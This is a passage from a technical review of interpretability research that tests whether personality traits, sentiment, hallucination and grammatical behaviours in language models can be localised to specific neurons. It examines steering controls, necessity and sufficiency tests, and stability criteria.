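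The selected neurons may account for well under half of a detailed prompt's effect on the trait score, with the rest coming from other parts of the model. This estimate assumes that a neutral prompt leaves each neuron roughly halfway between its high-trait and low-trait averages, so a *γ* of 0.5 would bring the selected neurons to the levels they have under a high-trait prompt. At that strength the trait score was 7.32, while a detailed prompt scored 9.35. The estimate is rough because the researchers recorded activations at one token, while the intervention continues throughout the answer.

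Zheng and colleagues describe the selected neurons as exclusive to one end of a trait. Their selection rule guarantees this, since a neuron's difference in means can't be both positive and negative. The rule doesn't show that a neuron is exclusive to one trait, or to personality in general. They did not report how steering one trait affected the other four.

### Making the model name a different trait

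Harada and Hamada changed neurons while the model sorted the 60 BFI-2 items by trait, so their experiment concerns how the model recognizes traits, not how it portrays them. For each trait, they changed the 30% of neurons with the highest average precision. To boost a neuron, they set it to the 99th percentile of its values on the target trait's items. To suppress it, they set it to the 1st percentile of its values on other items.

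They first changed neurons in layer 16, where the probe was most accurate, and checked which trait the probe then identified. Boosting only the target trait's neurons moved the probe's answer to that trait with almost no spillover (changes to a third trait). Suppressing only the correct trait's neurons mostly produced spillover, which is unsurprising because suppression doesn't favour any particular wrong answer. Doing both worked best, succeeding more than 80% of the time for some traits.

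The effects on the trait name the model produced were weaker, even though the researchers now changed the top 30% of neurons in the entire model, about 138,000 per trait. The best results reached about 50%, and extraversion was the easiest trait to produce. When the researchers aimed for agreeableness or neuroticism, the model often answered "extraversion" instead, and the interventions for conscientiousness and openness had little effect. Changing only layer 16, which had worked well on the probe, almost never produced the target trait's name.

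This contrast illustrates the difference between information a probe can read and information the model uses. The neurons in layer 16 add their output directly to the residual stream, which the probe reads, but the model's answer depends on how the remaining layers process the change. Harada and Hamada suggest that processing elsewhere in the model compensates for it. Another possibility is that the probe classifies the change as a trait but the later layers don't process it as one.

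The intervention can't distinguish neurons that help recognise an extravert from neurons that help produce the word "extraversion". Like the recording, it happens when the model is about to name a trait, and it affects only the first token of the answer. To test portrayal, researchers would have to check whether boosting the same neurons makes the model write more sociably in a story or conversation.

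The researchers also report that the neuron sets for different traits overlap less than random sets would, and they take this as a sign that each set is specific to one trait. Their scoring method contributes to this result. If the extraversion items rank highest for a neuron, the agreeableness items must rank lower, so a high score for one trait tends to mean a low score for another, even in random data. The frequent spillover into extraversion is more direct evidence, and it suggests that the neurons are not specific to one trait.

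### Would other neurons have worked as well?

The table lists four controls that would make these interventions more convincing.

| Control | NPTI | DPN-LE | BFI-2 experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same intervention on random or matched neurons | No | No | No |
| Test items that played no part in choosing the neurons | Yes | Yes, but apparently used to choose the strength | No, the same 60 items |
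| Effect on the other four traits | No | No | Yes, as wrong trait names |
| Effect on unrelated abilities | Mathematics, following instructions, common sense | Mathematics, factual questions | No |

The lack of random neurons matters most. Suppose that extraverted writing corresponds to one direction in the residual stream, and that each neuron's output vector points in a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between the two will average only about 0.0125 in size, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. But if a researcher raises every neuron whose cosine is positive and lowers every other one, the small effects add up. If *n* neurons each contribute a change of the same length, the cosine between the total change and the extraversion direction is about

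$$\frac{0.0125\,n}{\sqrt{n + (0.0125\,n)^2}}$$

This gives 0.42 for 1,400 neurons and 0.93 for 43,000. None of these neurons has any special connection to extraversion, yet together they can push the model almost straight towards it. The personality studies choose the direction of each change from recorded activations rather than output vectors, so random neurons might do much worse in their experiments, but only a control could show how much worse.

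A random set of neurons would also include many that respond to the difference between the prompts, since more than a quarter of the neurons in one layer of Llama-3-8B did so strongly. If the model scored 8.6 on the trait scale with the selected neurons changed and 6.5 with 1,400 random neurons changed, then selecting the neurons would have made a difference. That difference would be very small if the score with random neurons were 8.4.

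Wang and Veitch (2025) found that even that control could be misleading when they studied truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used Alpaca-7B, an older Llama model with 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Following an earlier study, they trained a probe on each head and picked the 16 heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers at these heads made the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure on 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, and the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000000016). By the usual standards, these results would show that the 16 chosen heads control truthfulness.

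Wang and Veitch then replaced the difference in means with the best change they could train for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. At the 16 selected heads, the trained change worked about as well as one that could use every head in the model, but random sets of 16 often did just as well. They also tried 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five of these were each enough alone, though none of the five had a particularly accurate probe.

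The selected heads looked better than random heads in the first comparison because the researchers used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the change. A head with a poor probe also has a small or noisy difference in means, so the random heads received a worse intervention. DPN-LE has this problem too, because it selects neurons by their difference in means and then adds that difference, so a random neuron would receive a much smaller change. A fair comparison would give random neurons changes of the same total size or, better still, changes trained to work as well as possible.

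A defender of the personality studies could reasonably object that training can build a new route to the behaviour at almost any location, whereas a simple difference in means relies on what the model already does. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions even after training, and truthfulness in attention heads may work differently from personality in MLP neurons. But if a new route can change the behaviour as well as an existing one, changing the behaviour doesn't show which kind the researcher has found.

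### Influence and the normal route

Changing certain neurons could change how extraverted a model's answers are, even if the model hardly uses those neurons when a prompt asks for an extravert. Normally, attention heads might carry information from the prompt to each new token, and thousands of neurons in many layers might respond to it. A researcher could bypass this process by boosting a few hundred neurons that happen to favour exclamation marks, parties and the word "we". The answers would become more extraverted, and suppressing the same neurons would make them less so. In the earlier experiments on empathy, persona prompts similarly changed a model's warmth mostly without using the direction that steers it.

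*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) identifies three questions that a successful change to a component leaves open: whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, whether changing another component would have worked better, and whether changes work better at locations that score higher in the original search. NPTI's results suggest that the answer to the last question may be no, since the layers with the most selected neurons were not the most effective ones to change.

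The experiments above don't test whether the neurons are necessary. To test that, a researcher would ask the model to play an extravert, hold the selected neurons at their neutral levels, and see how much of the extraversion disappears. NPTI switches some neurons off, but it boosts others at the same time and doesn't use a persona prompt. DPN-LE also changes both of its sets together. The closest result is Harada and Hamada's suppression test, in which a probe often stopped identifying the correct trait, but that test doesn't measure what the model writes.

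## When may a trait be called localised?

To call a trait localised, a researcher needs to show that a small, identifiable and stable set of neurons specifically produces it. This requires evidence on five criteria, each with its own experiment, so a successful intervention alone is not enough. The table assumes that a researcher has selected 500 neurons as the location of extraversion. A neuron's neutral level is its activation when the prompt doesn't specify a personality.

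| Criterion | Claim | Experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | The model needs these neurons to express the trait | Ask for an extravert, hold the 500 neurons at their neutral levels, and check that most of the extraversion disappears |
| Sufficiency | These neurons are enough to express it | Ask for an extravert, hold all the other MLP neurons at their neutral levels, and check that most of the extraversion remains |
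| Specificity | These neurons do little else | Repeat the necessity test and check that the other four traits, fluency and mathematics barely change |
| Stability | The search would find the same neurons again | Select neurons with new sentences, persona descriptions and topics, and check that the lists largely agree |
| Uniqueness | No other set would do as well | Exclude the 500 neurons, search again, and check that the next-best set fails the same tests |

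The necessity and sufficiency tests also need a control in which random neurons from the same layers take the place of the 500.

The sufficiency test leaves the neurons at the activation levels the prompt produces. Steering sets them to levels the researcher chooses, so it shows that the neurons can make the model extraverted at those levels, but not that they are sufficient in this sense. Even a positive result on the sufficiency test would apply only to MLP neurons, because the attention heads would still be working normally and could carry part of the trait.

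### Why removing one neuron may change nothing

Ablating neurons one at a time fails as a test of necessity when several neurons have the same effect. Suppose three neurons each add 4 points to a model's preference for a sociable reply, and the model writes one whenever the total is above 3. Ablating any one neuron reduces the total from 12 to 8, and ablating any two reduces it to 4, so the reply stays sociable until all three are ablated. Testing each neuron separately would therefore lead a researcher to conclude that none of the three matters.

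Testing every combination of neurons isn't practical, because Llama-3-8B has about 105 billion pairs alone, and in this example ablating even the right pair would have no visible effect. A more sensitive measure helps, because it can detect the preference dropping from 12 to 8 when one neuron is missing. But if other neurons become more active to compensate, the preference may not drop at all. The researcher then needs other evidence of which neurons work together, to ablate them as a group.

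Redundancy can also hide the role of a whole group of neurons. If two separate sets of 500 neurons can each produce extraversion, the model can still show the trait after one set is ablated. That result would show that neither set is the trait's only location, but the model might still use both.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) made the best-known claim about a single unit in a language model in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. This older design reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it, which in their network had 4,096 units. One unit took clearly different values after positive and negative film reviews. A simple cut-off on that unit classified 92.30% of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all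 4,096 units.

The unit also affected the text the network generated. When the researchers fixed it at a positive or negative value, the reviews mostly had the matching sentiment, though one "negative" sample begins "Great little item."

OpenAI's researchers illustrated the sentiment neuron with an activation map that colours each character of a review green or red as the network processes it. The map's six reviews came from a set of 100 "high contrast" ones, so it looks clearer than it would for typical reviews. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's post about the work, says that the neuron "contains almost all of the sentiment signal".

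Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested that statement in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training classifiers with and without the neuron. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on four sets of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
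| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the neuron never lowered the score by more than 0.7 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. A classifier with 100 units has an advantage over one with a single unit, so the neuron is still remarkable. But the other units clearly hold nearly all the same information, so the neuron isn't the only place where the network stores sentiment, even though Radford and colleagues had shown that it is almost enough to classify reviews.

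*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) takes the neuron as a sign that the network represents sentiment as a direction. This interpretation would fit both results, since a direction can depend heavily on one unit and still involve many others.

Neither study tests whether the network needs the neuron to write a positive review. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from their classifier's input, not from the running network, and they retrained the classifier so that it could use the other units. A network that lost the neuron while running could not adjust in this way.

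Their other experiment gives a reason for caution about maps that record only the last token. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford data. Accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17% when the classifier used the network's final state, but stayed at about 89% when it used the average over the whole text. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it may be less sensitive to the last word. A researcher can easily check this by adding a cheerful word to the end of the introverted sentences and redrawing the map.

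### Hallucination neurons

Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating things with no basis in fact. A 2025 study of "H-Neurons" reported that a tiny fraction of a model's neurons predicts and influences these errors. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 348,160 MLP neurons, and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it.

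One study asked a model each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The researchers then trained a probe to predict a question's group from each neuron's contribution to its layer. They used an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the probe's weights to exactly zero, and kept the neurons with nonzero weights. In Gemma, this left nine neurons for TriviaQA (general knowledge), with a probe AUC of 0.81; eight for BioASQ (biomedicine), with an AUC of 0.97; and four for NQ-Open (web questions), with an AUC of 0.63.

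A handful of neurons can predict hallucination, very well in one case. Cavus and colleagues applied five diagnostics to test whether hallucination is localised in these neurons. Two of the diagnostics compare sets of neurons by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with neurons that were not selected | More than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation beyond 0.7, in either direction, with an unselected one | 19 of 22 neurons (86%) |
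| Stability when the search is repeated on at least five random resamples of the data | Mean Jaccard similarity below 0.7 | TriviaQA 0.47, BioASQ 0.69, NQ-Open 0.45 |
| Agreement with a probe that spreads weight over correlated neurons (an L2 penalty) | Less than 50% of the selected neurons are among that probe's top neurons | TriviaQA 10%, BioASQ 25%, NQ-Open 0% |
| Intervention, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No fixed threshold | Small effects, discussed below |
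| Overlap between datasets and between models | Mean Jaccard similarity at or near zero | 0.29, 0.08 and 0 between datasets; 0.23 between the two models |

The first three results have a common cause. If twenty neurons rise and fall together, an L1 penalty tends to keep one of them and drop the rest, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. Two lists of equal length share about 62% of their neurons at a Jaccard similarity of 0.45 and about 82% at 0.69. The resamples all came from the same questions, so these figures may be too high. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb.

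The researchers switched the selected neurons off or doubled their activations while the model answered 500 questions, and repeated this with five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
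| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

On TriviaQA, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or 12 questions in 500. Cavus and colleagues report that this drop is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but their test compares switching off the selected neurons with no intervention. They also report that random neurons do not reproduce the drop, but switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Choosing the right neurons therefore accounts for only about 1 point, or five questions in 500. The paper gives no spread for the random figure, so we can't tell whether that point is more than noise. In MedGemma, switching off random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the selected neurons' effect and in the opposite direction.

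The conclusion that the neurons predict hallucination but are not its only location is well supported. The claim that they have a causal effect of their own has weaker support.

The probes also worked on other datasets, even where the selected neurons were different. The BioASQ and NQ-Open searches had no neurons in common, yet the probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ. A probe for extraversion could likewise work on every topic without showing that the same neurons matter each time.

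Most of these diagnostics would be easy to apply to personality neurons. Zheng and colleagues select neurons by their difference in means, which doesn't force a choice between correlated neurons, so their lists might be more stable. They could test this by splitting their 80 personality descriptions for each end of a trait into two halves, selecting neurons with each half, and comparing the two lists.

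### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Grammar provides a much stronger case for localisation. In English, the word after "an" must start with a vowel sound. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote such words, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14.

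The researchers were not looking for this rule. They ran the model on ten million texts, estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that were influential together unusually often. They then tested the groups on another ten million.

For the "an" group, they took 8,000 random prompts ending in that article and measured how far each intervention moved the model's next-word probabilities, using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. They count a group as necessary on a prompt if removing it gives a divergence of at least 0.7, and as sufficient if keeping only that group gives at most 0.2. In the sufficiency tests, they also left on four neurons that influence a large share of all predictions.

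| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove six random neurons | Close to 0 |
| Remove all 86,016 neurons except the four general ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four general ones | 0.053 |

For example, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential". Without the six neurons, its first choice is "crucial".

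These results meet the necessity criterion and nearly meet the sufficiency criterion. The six neurons are sufficient only within their own layers, since the attention heads and the other 26 layers were working normally. There is also good evidence of specificity, as 99.7% of the 20,339 test prompts on which the group was both necessary and sufficient ended in "an". Because predictions fail when the six neurons are removed, the model evidently has no equivalent set elsewhere that takes over.

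Stability is less certain. The effect holds on new text, but Shilov and colleagues note that the groups they find depend on the texts and settings used in the search. Another search might not return exactly the same six neurons.

The group also illustrates redundancy. On 100 of the prompts, the researchers switched off the other MLP neurons in the six layers, again except the four general ones, and tried every combination of the six. The table identifies neurons by layer and number.

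| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only 14:11888 and 5:3846 | 0.07 |
| Only 14:11888 | 0.68 |
| All except 14:11888 and 5:3846 | 0.65 |
| All except 14:11888, 5:3846 and 12:14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 14:11888 alone produces most of the effect of its group of six, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Anyone who tested the neurons by removing them one at a time would have dismissed all six. By contrast, in a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

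Behaviours as compact as this explain only part of what the model does. At least one group of up to 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The figure falls to 3.3% if a group has to explain at least twelve layers. Of the groups that the researchers classified, 42% involved common phrases and another 20% suppressed particular words.

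No comparable result appears to exist for a personality trait as of late 2026. Shilov and colleagues could easily have missed one in their search, because they used mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematics, and looked at one prediction at a time, whereas extraversion shows over many sentences. A dedicated search would need to find a group of neurons whose removal makes a model asked to play an extravert sound neutral, and which is enough on its own to keep the model sounding extraverted.

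### Do the same neurons matter every time?

A list of trait neurons usually comes from an average over hundreds or thousands of prompts. Such a list can be reproducible even if it doesn't describe what happens on any single prompt.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how large this problem is for circuits, sets of model parts that together produce a behaviour. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of parts with the most influence on the answer. They did this once with individual MLP neurons and once with larger parts (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). They estimated influence with two methods, so each cell in the table gives two figures.

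| Measure | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency: median share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's examples | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is removed instead of another task's | 0.7 points, 5.4 points | 29.4 points, 26.8 points |

The same larger parts matter from example to example, but they also matter for almost every task. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but most of the neurons that matter for one example don't matter for most others. In one model, Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

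Low consistency doesn't mean that the recurring neurons are a fluke. A tenth of a model's neurons is about 23,000 to 35,000, so 4% of that tenth is around 900 to 1,400. If the selection were random, practically none would recur in half of 1,000 examples. Removing the recurring neurons also did far more damage on most tasks than removing random ones. The exceptions were Boolean logic, where the difference was small, and a task of working out which person in a sentence receives something, where removing the recurring neurons had no effect.

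The two methods of estimating influence often identified different neurons. For the same task, their neuron-level circuits had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.16, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 28% of their neurons. A test of stability therefore has to vary the method as well as the sentences.

The neurons involved in personality could be less consistent than those involved in these tasks, because there are many more ways to sound extraverted than to add two numbers. Two extraverted replies might share only a small core of influential neurons, with the rest depending on the topic and wording. That would fit Wei and colleagues' finding that selected neurons change with the topic. A researcher could measure the core by identifying the influential neurons separately for each reply and counting how many recur, as Li and Subramani did.

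### Four locations in Llama-3-8B

Studies of the same model also disagree about where personality is. The table compares four that used versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Study | What the model was doing | Where the researchers recorded | Basis for the location | Location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues | Answering questions in character | All tokens of the answer | Number of neurons whose firing rates differ by over 10 points | Deeper layers |
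| Harada and Hamada | Naming the trait in a questionnaire item | End of the prompt | Layers of the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision | Layers 6–11 and 16–19 |
| Zheng and colleagues | About to answer in character | End of the prompt | High-trait and low-trait prompts form separate clusters | From layer 12, more clearly with depth |
| Allbert and colleagues | Answering varied requests in character | The model's responses | Observed effect on how the model expressed personality | Layer 18 |

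"Location" means something different in each row, so these results don't necessarily conflict. Suppose layer 10 has 200 neurons that separate extraverted from introverted prompts almost perfectly, and layer 28 has 4,000 that separate them slightly. Counting neurons above a low threshold would point to layer 28, while listing the best neurons would point to layer 10. Steering might work best in a layer between them, where the change can still influence many later layers.

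It also matters which tokens the activations are recorded at. A model playing an extravert writes different words from one playing an introvert, and it settles on the next word in its last layers. Some of the neurons that Deng and colleagues found in deep layers may therefore reflect vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues recorded before the answer began, which avoids differences between words already written, but their recordings may still reflect the model's choice of first word.

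The first layer whose PCA plot shows clusters is only an upper limit on where a trait difference first appears. The difference can be present in layer 8, for example, but be invisible in the plot because activations vary more with the question than with the trait. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a difference that appears early will usually remain readable later, and clusters in the last layer are not evidence that the last layer produced them.

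In Harada and Hamada's study, every prompt ended with the same words, so information about the questionnaire item could reach the last token only through attention. The earlier band of neurons might respond when that information arrives, and the later band might help prepare the answer. Harada and Hamada similarly suggest that the bands are two stages of processing, but they did not test what either band does.

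They also found many agreeableness neurons in the first layers, and note that this is consistent with instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to respond helpfully. But the earliest layers have had little opportunity to combine words, so these neurons may instead respond to individual words in the agreeableness items. Running the same items through the version of Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning would help to decide between these explanations, because if the early neurons are still there, the tuning did not create them.

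To compare locations, a researcher would use the same prompts for both tasks, naming a trait and answering in character, and record the same quantity at the same tokens. Applying all the scores to those recordings would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. If the band at layers 6–11 appeared only when the model was naming traits, it would be specific to that task and not to personality in general. Even if the results fully agreed on a layer, the researcher would still have to choose among its 14,336 neurons, and the five criteria would still apply to any set they picked.
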